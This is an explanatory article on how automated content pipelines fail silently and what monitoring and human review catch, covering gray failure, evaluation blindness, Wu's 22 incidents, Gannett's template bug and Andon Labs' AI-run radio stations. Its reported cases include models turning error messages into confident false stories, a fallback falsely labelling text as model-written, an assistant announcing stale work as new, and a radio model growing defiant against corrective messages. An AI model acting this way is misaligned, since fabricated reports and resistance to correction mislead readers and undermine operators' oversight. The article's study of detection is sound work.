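# Silent failure in automated content pipelines: how unsupervised feedback loops degrade output, and what monitoring and human review can catch

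## What an automated content pipeline is and when its failures are silent

An automated content pipeline is a chain of software steps that selects a subject, generates text, images or audio about it, checks the result, publishes it and measures the response. A large language model, a program that produces text by predicting how a passage continues, usually does the writing. Some publishers run these pipelines with very few people. Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating local news* describes a company whose software lets one-person newsrooms automate writing, publishing and marketing. At the business site Quartz, a single writer who appears to rely heavily on AI produces more than 50 stories a day (Waugh, 2026, *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*). Doomscroll.FM, an openly satirical broadcast channel on air since July 2025, has no editor. Software researches the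 news, writes and voices the script, and publishes the result.

A failure is silent when every signal the operator watches stays in its normal range, and a pipeline of this kind can publish nonsense for weeks in that state. A silent failure can begin when software turns an internal error into plausible content, when a pipeline gets stuck on its own earlier output, or when pursuing clicks or sales lowers the quality of the content.

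### The stages of a pipeline

Hernandez, Amado-Salvatierra and Hernandez Rizzardini (2026), in *An AI Factory for Technology Education*, describe a working pipeline in unusual detail. Between March and July 2026 it published 26 multi-page guides to AI software, and a person approved the work at several points. By contrast, a hypothetical website might publish 400 articles a day and favour topics that earned clicks, with nobody reading the articles before they appear.

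A pipeline first selects topics. In the guide pipeline, scripts scan 11 YouTube channels and eight Reddit forums, group the items they find by topic, and score each group. The score weights how strongly the topic is trending at 0.4, the availability of documentation at 0.3, and the depth of the sources at 0.3. The 400-article site uses a simpler rule, ranking topics by the clicks that earlier articles on them received and filling the day's slots with the highest-ranked ones.

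The pipeline then retrieves sources. Hernandez and colleagues use videos and forum threads to find out what readers want to know, but require official documentation to support every claim in the guide. The 400-article site runs a web search and passes the first few results to the model. The model's context, which is the text it receives when it generates, includes these results, its instructions and any history of its earlier output. The model depends on the retrieved sources for anything that happened after its training.

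The next step after generation is an automated check. The guide pipeline applies a filter built from 24 known patterns of machine-written prose and runs several checklists, including one that requires social media posts to be between 200 and 250 words. The software agent that writes the text also runs the checklists, with no separate reviewer model. Hernandez and colleagues did not measure factual error rates, so it is unknown how many mistakes get past these checks. On the 400-article site, the check confirms that an article has a headline, an image and at least 500 words, and a script then publishes it.

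After publication, the guide pipeline computes an engagement score for each promotional post, equal to reactions plus three times comments plus two times shares. Readers have to comment a keyword to receive a guide, so comments almost completely dominate the score (their correlation with it is 0.999 across 63 posts). The score is a proxy metric, a measurable stand-in for the quality the operator wants. It tracks how many people asked for a guide but doesn't measure whether they learned anything from it. It is also hard to interpret as a measure of demand. The mean score fell by 33 percent between the first and second periods of analysis, and the data were not enough to distinguish a change in the platform's reach from tired readers or weaker topics.

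In the last stage, adjustment, an automated analysis turns the scores into rules twice a week and writes them to a strategy file, which the topic-selection and writing steps read before every run. Posts with a contrarian opening line scored 1.83 times the baseline in the first period, and that style became the default. On the 400-article site, each night's clicks determine the next day's ranking of topics.

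### Where the loops close

In a feedback loop, a system's output, or the response to it, becomes part of the system's later input. Such a loop can form in two places in a content pipeline.

The content itself can feed back into the pipeline. Yesterday's articles may return as context, for instance when a developer adds them to the prompt to keep the style consistent. They may return as sources when the web search finds the site's own article or another site's rewrite of it. They may also return as training data if the operator later trains a model on the archive. The guide pipeline has a mild version of this loop. Its writing agent keeps notes from run to run on which structures the operator approved and which angles the operator rejected. The index to those notes loads into the agent's instructions each time, so the operator's corrections return along with the agent's own habits.

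The other feedback loop runs through the audience. A topic that gets many clicks on Monday fills more of Tuesday's 400 slots, so Tuesday's readers have a narrower choice of topics. Such a loop can also correct mistakes. In the guide pipeline, an early rule favoured openings built around the creator's own story, but the analysis step withdrew the rule after that style ranked worst in later data. Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that five months of data are not enough to show whether the system will keep revising itself or settle on a few fixed rules.

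### Gray failure

Engineers encountered silent failures in data centres long before language models wrote articles. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes one kind, drawing on incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Much fault-handling software treats a component as either working or stopped, but a gray failure falls between the two. For example, the part of a server that handles requests may hang while a separate part keeps sending a "heartbeat", the regular signal that the machine is running. Because the error-handling software still receives heartbeats, it does nothing, and customers get no service.

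Their definition turns on this mismatch, which they call differential observability. A system is in gray failure when at least one application that uses it observes bad health while the system's own observer observes good health. On the 400-article site, readers take the place of the application and the operator's dashboard takes the place of the observer:

| | Readers find sound articles | Readers find nonsense |
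|---|---|---|
| **Dashboard normal** | No failure, or a fault still too small to matter | Gray failure |
| **Dashboard shows a fault** | Early warning, or a false alarm | Open failure, and repair begins |

Huang and colleagues also separate the observer from the reactor, the part of the system that acts on what the observer finds. Gray failure causes damage because the reactor never starts. In one Azure case, virtual machines had severe external network problems, but their heartbeats kept arriving by an internal route, so no recovery began until a user complained.

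Gray failures in the cloud often worsen until even a crude detector can catch them. A program that slowly leaks memory, for example, will eventually crash. In a content pipeline, a nonsensical article takes up no more memory than a good one, so the gray state can last until someone reads the site carefully. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) applies the idea of gray failure to a language-model system and uses a matching test, under which an incident has a silent phase if the system was failing while all automated indicators stayed green.

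### Evaluation blindness

Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, gives the idea a formal definition. Let *M* be the set of measurements an operator has deployed and *s* the state the system is in. Then

δ(*s*, *M*) = 1 if at least one measurement in *M* gives a value outside its normal range, and 0 otherwise.

A failure is evaluation-blind when δ = 0. The expected time to detection is then infinite as long as the set of measurements *M* stays the same. People can discover the failure only if someone adds a new measurement, the harm becomes visible elsewhere, or a person examines the output directly.

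For the 400-article site, *M* might contain uptime, latency, error rate, articles published and clicks. Suppose the site publishes a fluent report of a council meeting that never took place. All five measurements stay normal because the server is up, the page loads quickly and without errors, the day's count reaches 400, and readers click.

When a browser requests a page, the server returns a numeric status code, such as 200 for success or 500 for an internal error. The code shows whether the page was delivered, not whether its text is true. Uptime and latency have the same limit. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter in the company's guidance on running large services, recommends monitoring four basic signals: latency, traffic, errors and saturation (how close a service is to its capacity). It counts a success code with the wrong content as an error that only end-to-end tests,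 which exercise the whole service as a user would, can detect. An operator who graphs only status codes will therefore miss these errors.

*Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a case in which output degraded while the system appeared healthy. In tests of software that routes requests to several language models, two processes sometimes handled the same conversation at once. Each read the history, added a turn and wrote the history back, so the later write erased the earlier turn. The model then answered from an incomplete context. Every request returned code 200, and latency, error rate and server health did not change. The fault was discovered only because scores dropped without explanation on a separate test of how well the model kept up its assigned persona. Pandey and Singh, who work for the vendor Metriqual, conclude that the most severe failures in such software are silent.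 Their catalogue has only five entries, two of them silent, so it supports their account of how this failure happens better than their claim about severity.

Bajaj divides evaluation blindness into two kinds, which call for different responses from an operator. Blindness is incidental when the available signals could reveal the failure but nobody has installed the monitor. This happened in the guide pipeline when one topic briefing came from a fallback web search instead of the usual scan and missed a directly relevant topic while still looking authoritative. A record of what the scan had returned would have exposed the problem. Every briefing now opens with such a record, and the pipeline halts if, for example, fewer than five channels return results.

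Monitoring is structurally blind to a failure when no analysis of the available signals could distinguish it from normal operation. For example, if the only report of a council meeting on the web is false, an article that follows it faithfully will agree with all its sources, and no analysis of the site's own data will reveal the error. The operator would need a different kind of evidence, such as confirmation from the council by phone.

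The boundary between structural and incidental blindness is less firm than the definition suggests. Bajaj's main example of structural blindness is a bug in a widely used library for training language models, which corrupted the training calculation while the usual curves looked normal. A contributor found it by comparing the code with a published specification, so a team that routinely made this comparison would have had a way to detect the bug. In 2017, Huang and colleagues drew a related distinction between gray failures caused by a poor observer, which engineers can fix, and those that no single component can detect. Bajaj judged most of the deployment failures in three of the study's six classes to be incidental, which is encouraging for operators.

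### How often failures are silent

Bajaj also tried to measure how often failures are silent. Of 36 incidents with verifiable public sources, 19 (53 percent) were silent, meaning that no monitoring alert fired and an audit, a manual review or a user complaint revealed the problem. The share across the full dataset of 50 incidents was 52 percent, but this is weak support for the 53 percent figure because the other 14 incidents are synthetic composites that Bajaj assembled from anonymised patterns.

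There are good reasons to be cautious about this number. Bajaj is a single independent researcher who chose and labelled the incidents. A second engineer labelled the class of failure for 20 of them and agreed every time, but did not label whether they were silent. Bajaj discloses that this engineer also wrote a paper that Bajaj cites. Some labels look debatable. The paper opens with *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a lawyer filed citations to court cases that ChatGPT had invented, as an example of a failure that set off no alert, yet the dataset lists it as "delayed". All five evaluation failures count as silent by definition, and without them the share is 14 of 31, or 45 percent. Even if the 36 incidents were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way.

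This sample is far from random, since it draws on court documents, regulatory filings, academic papers, company postmortems and press reports. Small faults that an alarm caught within minutes rarely reach a court, which raises the silent share. The share is also lowered because failures that nobody has discovered yet are missing from the sample. The figure supports the claim that silent failures are common among serious public incidents, but it does not measure how often content pipelines fail silently.

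A much larger dataset also suggests that people detect many of the failures, though it uses a different measure. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined hundreds of thousands of incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024, so it did not rely on dramatic cases. People, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents in generative AI services, against 13.7 percent in other cloud services. Among the high-severity incidents studied closely, 14.5 percent were "invalid inference", meaning that the service returned a result without an error, but the output was wrong or the content filter had malfunctioned. Users often reported these. The difference in reporting rates may be partly because 45.9 percent of the generative AI services were still in development or preview. Monitoring may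 also have improved since early 2024, and a human report does not prove that no monitor raised an alert.

### Where people can intervene

A human checkpoint is a point where a person examines content and can stop it. Operators often say "a human in the loop" without specifying which of three quite different arrangements they mean.

Approval before publication holds each item until someone accepts it. In the guide pipeline, the operator approves first the outline and then the finished package. The operator estimates that this and the related work took about 30 minutes per guide, and about 10 minutes in a later, leaner deployment. At 10 minutes each, approving 400 articles a day would take about 67 hours of work daily. News articles are shorter than guides, but even two minutes each would add up to more than 13 hours a day, and two minutes is not long enough to check many facts.

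Sampled review after publication takes far less work, because a person reads only some of the pipeline's output. Wu, for example, spends half an hour a week reading the system's output as a user would. The drawbacks are that readers may see nonsense before the reviewer does, and that errors outside the sample go unexamined.

An organisation can have reviewers without giving any of them the authority to stop the system. A reviewer who finds an invented council meeting in an article may be able to withdraw that article while the pipeline keeps producing others from the same fault. In the terms of Huang and colleagues, this is an observer with no reactor. Detection delay is the time from the start of a failure until someone able to act learns of it, so it continues until the reviewer's message reaches a person who can halt publication. If that takes 12 hours, the site publishes another 200 articles.

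## How internal errors become plausible published content

An ordinary program usually stops when an input is missing, but a machine-learning model calculates its answer from whatever numbers it receives, so its answer only gets slightly worse. This is easiest to see in systems that predate language models.

### Stale tables and default values

Zinkevich's *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to Google's engineering practice, warns that silent failures are more common in machine-learning systems than in other software. Typically, a system relies on a table of data that another process has stopped updating. The system adjusts to the ageing data, so its results stay reasonably good and decline only gradually. Google's app store once used a table that was six months out of date, and refreshing it raised the app install rate by 2 percent. Comparing installs with the previous week's would not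 have exposed the loss, because both weeks depended on the same stale table.

Data can also go missing when engineers copy a pipeline. At Google Plus, Google's former social network, one pipeline discarded older posts because it was built to rank fresh ones. Engineers copied it to build a feed in which older posts still mattered, and the copy discarded them too.

A failed request causes a further problem if the software fills the gap with a default value. Suppose the hypothetical 400-article site also ranks topics by reading time, which it gets from an analytics service. On Tuesday the requests for council news fail, and the code records 0 seconds for each article, which the database accepts as a valid value. That night the ranking step treats council news as a topic that readers abandon at once, and cuts it. If the operator later trains a model on these logs, the model will learn the same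 error and keep it after an engineer has fixed the request. Recording "unknown" would be safer, because the ranking step would have to skip the article or stop.

*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) argues that teams should treat data as a production asset on a par with the algorithm, since input errors can cancel any gain in speed or accuracy. Engineers may mistake these errors for real changes in the world. In *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring*, Huyen (2022) attributes many apparent shifts in data to internal faults, such as missing values that software filled in wrongly. The technical head of a monitoring company gave Huyen an informal estimate that human error caused 80 percent of the shifts his service caught.

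Most of the underlying faults are ordinary. *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) draws on almost 15 years of experience with Google's machine-learning pipelines to examine the outages of one of the largest and oldest. It found that most were not specific to machine learning. Huyen reports that 60 of the 96 outages had causes not directly related to machine learning, such as a scheduler's mistake or incorrectly joined data. *Demystifying ML in Production* (McGlohon, 2021) reports that 30 percent were "inherent to ML" and 40 percent "inherent to distributed systems", meaning systems that run across many machines. These shares need not add up to 100 percent because Papasian and Underwood classified the outages on two separate scales. All of these counts cover failures that somebody noticed, so they can't establish how often silent failures have ordinary causes.

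### Wu's record of 22 incidents

A stale table makes a ranking slightly worse, but when a language model sits further down the pipeline, an equally ordinary fault can lead to a fluent but false statement. Wu calls this behaviour fail-plausible, meaning that the system turns an internal error into output that is coherent and fits its context but is false. Unlike an ordinary gray failure, it also gives the reader a convincing substitute for the missing content.

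Wu studied a personal assistant that he built and runs on a single Mac. About 40 scheduled jobs collect material, summarise it and send digests to him through messaging apps. It has one main reader and publishes nothing to the public, but it selects, generates and delivers content much as a publishing pipeline does. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu recorded 22 incidents that had a silent phase and for which he completed a full analysis of the causes. Most came to light because a person read the output. Wu sorted them by how the error escaped notice:

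| Class of cause | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the computer or platform | 1, plus 6 smaller events | A text tool on the Mac aborted on an invalid character and took the monitoring script down for seven days |
| Mistaken design assumptions | 4 | A program read a model's reply by line position, the model omitted a line, and a separator appeared as a title |
| Errors swallowed or diluted | 5 | An exhausted quota reached the user as "502: Bad Gateway" |
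| Fabrication | 4 | Error messages became an analysis of a platform crisis |
| Omitted steps and blind diagnostic tools | 8 | A finished daily job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

Eighteen of the 22 incidents fall outside the fabrication class, so in this system, too, conventional faults made up most of the record.

Wu reports silences of 13 hours to 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the assistant saved notes in a file called HEARTBEAT.md, a name that the underlying software reserved for a control file. Text in that file instructed the model to reply with a bare acknowledgement code if nothing needed attention. Another component removed the code from outgoing messages, so the user received no reply to anything he sent.

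In the 60-day case, a backup failed because macOS denied scheduled programs access to an external disk. The operators' diagnostic tools hit the same restriction and returned nothing, which the software recorded as "normal". This is another case of the default-value problem, because the software treated a check that was denied access as one that had found nothing.

Both ends of the range are uncertain. Wu elsewhere describes the same 60 days as an investigation, and the operators tested six explanations over several weeks. They must have known about the failure for part of that time, so the detection delay was shorter than 60 days. At the other end, the catalogue includes a nine-hour outage during which three alarms failed.

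The study is also limited to one system on one operating system. Wu and Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, operated the system together and classified the incidents without independent annotators. Claude also helped write the incident analyses and drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. The study misses failures that were still silent when it ended. Wu has published the analyses and code, so others can check the counts, but the causes assigned to the incidents rest on the operators' judgement. Wu does not claim that the frequencies apply elsewhere. The individual chains of events are more useful, because one well-documented case is enough to show that a failure can happen in a particular way.

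### From a malformed character to a false crisis

One of the fabrications began in a nightly job that looks for themes across about 290 notes. First, a model extracts the main points from the notes, and a script saves them in a cache, a temporary store. Then a model reads the cache and writes a digest of the connections between the points.

Text that the system had collected from the web contained a stray surrogate, one of the numbers that Unicode, the standard for encoding characters, reserves for use in pairs. A surrogate on its own is not a valid character, and the program writing a request to the model failed when it reached this one, leaving the request truncated. The adapter, which forwards requests to models, rejected the request with code 400, the standard code for a bad request. So far the software had worked properly, detecting an error and reporting it.

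The report then went to the wrong place. Command-line programs have two output channels, standard output for results and standard error for diagnostic messages. The first stage's logging function wrote its diagnostics to standard output. The script that called it saved everything on that channel as extracted points, and the cache filled with lines reading "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON". (JSON is the data format of the request.)

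The second model received these lines with an instruction to find themes across subject areas. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", named after a real service for sharing AI models, and the system delivered it as a routine digest. Wu suggests that the model chose this subject because platform trouble is the most likely story to fit a set of error codes. This guess is reasonable, but Wu reports no experiment to test it, such as giving the model different error messages.

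The most important repair was adding `>&2` to the shell script's logging function, which sends its output to standard error. Had the redirection been there originally, the script would not have captured the diagnostics, and the second model would never have received an error code. Wu also made the software remove malformed characters, set a policy for encoding errors, and added prompt instructions against treating polluted input as content. He regards prompt instructions as the last layer of defence and does not claim that they are sufficient.

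The redirection would have prevented this story but not recovered the missing points. The second model would have received a shorter or empty list, and a model told to find themes may invent some. A pipeline therefore also needs to set a minimum amount of usable input, as the guide pipeline does.

Two other fabrications Wu describes also began with material in the model's context. In one, the system saved an automatic alert in the chat history as if it were an ordinary message. When the user asked an unrelated question about software architecture 36 minutes later, the model replied that it had received a follow-up task from the alert and told him to change a security setting on his Mac. In the other, the model announced in an evening digest that a version of Wu's project had been publicly released, though that version existed only in an internal list of changes. It had inferred the release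 from a list of the day's relevant research papers.

The evening digest doesn't quite fit Wu's general account, in which a model turns polluted context into fabrication. The list of papers was accurate but had no label explaining where it came from and what it was for. Removing error messages from the context would have prevented the false crisis but not the false release.

### Errors that lose their cause

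In the false crisis, the full error message went to the wrong channel. Error dilution is a different fault, in which a message reaches the right person after losing the information that would make it useful.

Wu's evening digest failed two days in a row with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway", which means only that one server received a bad response from another. The main model provider had been failing, so a circuit breaker (software that stops sending requests to a failing service) had switched the system to a backup provider. The backup was on a free plan, and daytime jobs had already used up its quota.

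The provider's response explained the problem, but the adapter wrapped that explanation inside a 502 error. The proxy read only the error's short description, not the body containing the explanation. The client program then cut what remained to a code and a standard phrase. Each step was reasonable in isolation because short error messages are easier to handle, but together they removed the information the user needed to fix the problem by buying more quota or moving the daytime jobs.

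Pandey and Singh describe the same confusion in software that routes requests to several models. Engineers may blame the network for an error about unreadable data when another layer caused it by mishandling the model's reply.

The 502 failure was not silent by a strict definition, because the user received an error message instead of a digest. Wu counts it as silent because nobody could act on the message, and acknowledges that others might classify two or three of the incidents differently. Dilution matters more in a content pipeline, where the next recipient of an error may be another model. A person who sees "502" will at least know that something broke, but a model may use it as material for an article.

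Software can also hide an error completely. In Wu's system, a summary of automatic checks counted those that returned "fail" but ignored those that crashed and returned "error", so it reported that all the rules held while some checks were not running.

### Fallbacks that look healthy

A fallback is a substitute that software uses when its first choice fails. Fallbacks are often useful, since a reader would probably prefer an hour-old weather forecast to an error page. They become dangerous when later steps can't distinguish a substitute from a normal result.

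*Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026; not the Pandey who co-wrote *Failure Atlas*) describes a case in which a service that supplied user profiles began to time out occasionally. The system responded with cached or default values, which had the correct structure but lacked important fields. The next step applied its eligibility rules as though the profiles were complete, and wrongly approved a small group of requests. The logs recorded no failure, and engineers found the problem only when they compared the times of slow responses with changes in the decisions.

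A content pipeline can have the same fault. If a listings service returns last week's concert programme in the usual format, the 400-article site will recommend concerts that have already happened. A format check would pass, because every entry has a title, a venue and a date. To catch the error, the pipeline would need to compare the dates with today's, or the service would need to mark its response as old.

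Time limits can trigger fallbacks too. Pandey describes a system that had to answer within 100 to 150 milliseconds. Under heavy load, it skipped the step that added background information and used a simpler model. It still met its speed target, but its answers became more generic and were sometimes wrong.

Later steps may then make a wrong value look better supported. In another of Pandey's cases, a pipeline had to identify a client from partial details and chose a near-duplicate record. The next steps fetched that client's profile and applied risk rules to it. Every step passed its own validation, and the result was consistent but about the wrong client. The error took several days to discover. A news pipeline that confuses two councillors with the same name could likewise add the wrong party, photograph and voting record, all consistent with one another. Pandey names no systems and gives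 no dates or counts of affected users, so the cases illustrate how these failures work but not how common they are.

When the model call for a weekly review failed in Wu's system, a fallback script picked out leftover headings and presented them as the review. It also wrote into the status file that a model had produced the text, whether or not one had. The result looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks. This fabrication came from a few lines of conventional code, although Wu introduces it as one of four cases in which language models turned polluted context into falsehoods. A publisher with no language model in its pipeline can therefore have the same problem.

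Many teams have no measurement that could reveal a bad substitute. Murphy and Underwood's *Unsolved Problems in MLOps* cites a 2024 survey in which half of the responding machine-learning practitioners did not monitor their model's performance in production. The paper attributes this largely to the difficulty of defining a quality threshold when users keep asking new questions. A fallback is easier to monitor than quality in general, since the code that activates it can also count how often it runs. But a log entry alone may not be enough. A filter in Wu's system fell back to an unfiltered mode for five days, and nobody read the log line recording this.

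### Trigger, amplifier and concealer

Wu found three layers of cause in nearly every incident. The trigger is the external event that starts the failure, the amplifier is the design flaw that spreads it, and the concealer is whatever stops people from noticing. In the false crisis, the malformed character was the trigger and the diagnostics on standard output were the amplifier. The most obvious concealer was that nothing checked the model's text before it was delivered.

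Wu argues that repairing only the trigger is cosmetic, and that every recurrence in the study followed such a repair. This is persuasive because a pipeline will always encounter another malformed character, timeout or exhausted quota. If Wu had only cleaned up the characters, any other failed request in the first stage could still have put error messages in the cache.

The evidence from the incidents is much weaker. Wu's clearest example is a missing import, a line that loads code a program needs. The operators added the line in one place, and two days later an automated tool made the same omission in eight scripts. But Wu does not report how many trigger-only repairs held. The claim that every recurrence followed a trigger-only repair would be true whether two of 30 such repairs failed or two of three, though the repairs would look fairly reliable in the first case and terrible in the second.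 Hindsight may also bias the classification, because people are more likely to call a repair superficial once the fault has returned.

Wu also combines two ways a repair can fall short. It can remove the trigger but leave the amplifier, or correct one piece of code but leave the same mistake possible elsewhere. The missing import recurred because the operators had fixed it in only one place. This supports searching the whole codebase for similar mistakes, but it provides little evidence about triggers and amplifiers.

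The operators turned some lessons into automatic scans of all the code, and Wu recorded no recurrence of the faults these scans covered. The study ended on 11 June 2026, nine days after the last incident period closed, so there was little time for faults to recur after the most recent scans were added. Deeper repairs can also cause new failures. To fix one silent failure, the operators introduced a shared helper for retrying failed commands, and it stopped twenty scripts partway through.

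An operator can follow Wu's advice without accepting the claim about recurrence, because each repair has a different benefit. Fixing the trigger restores the lost input. Fixing the amplifier keeps other errors from spreading the same way, and fixing the concealer lets the operator detect unexpected errors sooner when they get through.

### Public cases of missing output checks

In August 2023 the newspaper company Gannett published automated reports of high-school games in the *Columbus Dispatch* and several other papers it owns. One football report became notorious for the phrase "close encounter of the athletic kind". A soccer report had a more obvious fault. Its first sentence, reproduced in Axios' *Dispatch pauses AI sports writing program* (2023), contained the field names `[[WINNING_TEAM_MASCOT]]` and `[[LOSING_TEAM_MASCOT]]` where the teams' nicknames belonged.

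The software came from a small company called Lede AI and did not use a language model. In On the Media's *The Story Behind Gannett's AI Debacle*, co-founder Jay Allred explained that the software classified each result, for example as a blowout or a late comeback, then chose a template that people had written and inserted the names and scores. Allred blamed the unfilled fields on bugs in code that the company had written specifically for Gannett, but a person had written the awkward phrase, and it had been in the database for years. The interviewer, Micah Loewinger, counted more than 140 articles from that year with this or similar phrases on the site of Allred's own news organisation.

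A published *Dispatch* rule required staff to verify the accuracy of AI-generated content before using it in reporting. Gannett did not answer when Axios asked whether its newsrooms had reviewed the sports reports, so it is unclear whether nobody read them or somebody read them and missed the fault. A simple search for double square brackets before publication would have caught it either way, but readers on social media found it instead. Gannett paused the tool in all the local markets where it was in use, and the *Dispatch* added correction notes to several stories, according to KSL's *Gannett to pause AI experiment after botched high school sports articles*.

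In Wu's terms, the bug in the special code was the trigger, the use of one program across many papers was the amplifier, and the lack of an effective output check was the concealer. Yet the failure was not fail-plausible, because a template prints whatever is in the field, and anyone who read the sentence could see the error. A language model with the same gap in its data might leave out the nicknames or supply likely ones that belong to other schools. The sentence would then read well, and a search for brackets would find nothing.

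A more recent error at the *New York Times* was of this less visible kind. *AI journalism mistakes* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the newspaper published an AI-generated summary of the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from him. Checks of spelling, format or fluency could not have exposed the mistake, and even an editor who knows a politician's views well may accept a summary that represents them fairly. To catch the error, somebody had to compare the quotation with a recording or transcript.

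DeLong's *The LLM-Generating Machine Underneath the Dining-Room Side-Table Hallucinates Again* describes a small case from July 2026 in which a false update went out without review. A scheduled assistant, running on the same open-source framework as Wu's system, OpenClaw, posts updates to his Telegram channel. At 12:13 and again at 3:13 it reported that there were no new briefs. At 6:34 it announced that a comprehensive brief was complete and described its contents in detail. The brief was real, but it had been there since 3 July, and the diagnosis he published traced the announcement to a hallucination in the job's reporting step. DeLong noticed because he already knew about the brief. Before the message went out, comparing the file's date with the time of the previous run would have shown that the brief was old.

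## How a pipeline that feeds on its own output gets stuck

A pipeline that keeps taking in its own output can degrade even when every component works as designed, no character is malformed, and no request fails.

### Four radio stations

In December 2025 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems by having them run real businesses, gave four language models a radio station each. *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (Andon Labs, 2026) covers about five months of broadcasts. Andon Labs gave each model $20 and told it to develop its own radio personality and turn a profit. It also told each model that, as far as the model knew, it would broadcast forever. The models bought songs, planned the schedule, talked between tracks, took listeners' calls, tracked audience figures and searched the web for news. Nobody approved the material before it went on air.

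In its first week, the station run by Google's Gemini introduced songs with short, warm anecdotes, and Andon Labs thought it was arguably the best of the four stations. After 96 hours it was already short of material and was pairing historical disasters with ironic songs. It followed an account of the 1970 Bhola cyclone, which killed an estimated 500,000 people, with Pitbull's "Timber".

On 17 December Andon Labs replaced the station's first model, Gemini 3 Pro, with Gemini 3 Flash, and corporate phrases such as "structural recalibration" began to appear. The catchphrase "Stay in the manifest" first aired on 6 January. By 10 January the station was using it 80 times a day, and by 14 January 229 times a day, or about once every six minutes. By February all the commentary had the same paragraph structure, jargon and sign-off. Only the name of the show changed, rotating through eight titles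 tied to the time of day.

The template filled about 99 percent of the station's commentary, and according to The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*, this lasted 84 days. If that period began in early February, it ended at about the time Andon Labs replaced the model again, in the last days of April, so the station may never have stopped using the template on its own.

An operator who watched only uptime and revenue would have had little cause for concern. The station stayed on air and was the only one of the four to close a sponsorship deal, worth $45. Andon Labs knew what was happening from an office radio that plays only these four stations, and it called the result unbearable to listen to. It let the stations run to see what they would do. The experiment therefore shows how far a pipeline can drift when nobody intervenes, but not how long an ordinary operator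 would take to notice. A daily count of repeated phrases would have flagged the change within days.

The other stations had the same instruction and tools, but their output developed differently. OpenAI's GPT wrote slow, consistently varied prose that mentioned specific producers and release years. The Decoder reports its vocabulary diversity as 35 percent, well above that of the other stations. This figure is a type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The ratio falls as a text gets longer, because common words recur, so it is a fair comparison only between samples of similar length.

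xAI's Grok mixed its internal reasoning with its broadcasts and at one stage repeated the same weather message every three minutes. In May Andon Labs switched the station to a newer model, Grok 4.3. Only about 3 percent of the new model's 5,404 messages contained any speech, but Andon Labs thought that speech sounded more human than before. If the station's history carried over, the new model had months of its predecessor's catchphrases in its context and still behaved very differently. An old history would then be only part of what keeps a station repetitive.

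Anthropic's Claude got stuck on a subject instead of a phrase. It kept returning to a shooting by immigration officers in Minneapolis and spent the rest of its budget on protest songs. Andon Labs considers the choice of event "probably arbitrary" and expects other news would have set off the same behaviour. When the model later tried to quit, Andon Labs tried to correct it with automated messages of encouragement, but these fed the loop. The model treated them as coming from an authority and became more defiant.

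Each model ran one station once, so there is no way to tell whether a second Gemini station would have ended up the same way. The model changes also make the cause harder to identify, because the jargon appeared after one of them. The best evidence for a feedback loop is that the catchphrase first appeared 20 days after the switch to Gemini 3 Flash and became more frequent while the model stayed the same. A direct test would run one model twice over the same weeks, once with its accumulated history and once without.

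### Each output becomes the next input

Mathematicians describe such a loop as a repeated map. A rule *F* takes the current state *x* and returns the next one:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*x*ₜ)

Applying a simple rule to a number, then to each result, can produce three kinds of behaviour. The rule "halve the number and add 1" takes 10 to 6, then 4, 3 and 2.5, and approaches 2 from any starting point. The rule "subtract the number from 4" takes 1 to 3, then back to 1, and keeps alternating. The rule "double the number" takes 1 to 2, then 4 and 8, and the results keep growing.

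*Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) adapts these ideas to text. Here *F* inserts the current text into a prompt and runs the model, and the output becomes the next text. A loop is contracting if, after some point, all its outputs stay within one cluster of similar meanings. It is oscillating if it keeps returning to the same few clusters, and exploratory if it keeps moving without settling. The cluster where a contracting loop ends is an attractor, a narrow range of outputs that a repeated process moves towards and tends to stay in.

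Some repetition is inevitable if the model always picks the most probable next word, which is called greedy decoding. There are only finitely many texts below a given length, and under greedy decoding each text leads to exactly one successor. The loop must therefore eventually produce a text it has produced before, and then repeat the same cycle. In principle, the repetition could take longer to start than anyone would run the loop.

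Most pipelines use sampling instead, in which the model draws each word at random according to its probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws the less likely words. With sampling, the same input can produce different outputs, so the loop can leave a cycle.

The state of a radio station or news site usually includes a long history as well as the last output. Suppose the hypothetical 400-article site includes its ten latest articles in every prompt as style examples. A new catchphrase in one article will appear in the next ten prompts. If the model copies it 5 percent of the time, those prompts will produce an average of half a copy, and the phrase will probably die out. At 15 percent, they will produce an average of 1.5 copies, and the phrase will tend to spread. Each prompt then contains more examples of it, which may make copying even more likely. Growth slows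 once most articles contain the phrase.

The Gemini station's figures fit this pattern. If the catchphrase went out once on 6 January, its use roughly tripled every day until 10 January, then rose by about 30 percent a day until 14 January. Three data points are too few to confirm the explanation, but it would account for similar stations ending up so different, because a small difference in the copying rate decides whether a phrase disappears or takes over.

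### Repeated paraphrase, translation and revision

In controlled experiments, a model processes its own text with no news, listeners or money involved. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, took the first sentence from each of 450 documents, divided equally among book summaries, film scripts and BBC news. Four models rephrased each sentence 50 times in a row, with only the previous version as input each time.

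Under greedy decoding, most chains soon reached a fixed sentence or a short cycle. One model kept alternating between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". With sampling, the chains produced many more different sentences. In a longer test of 500 rounds with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, 66 to 76 percent of chains, depending on the type of text, still produced at least one new sentence in the last 50 rounds.

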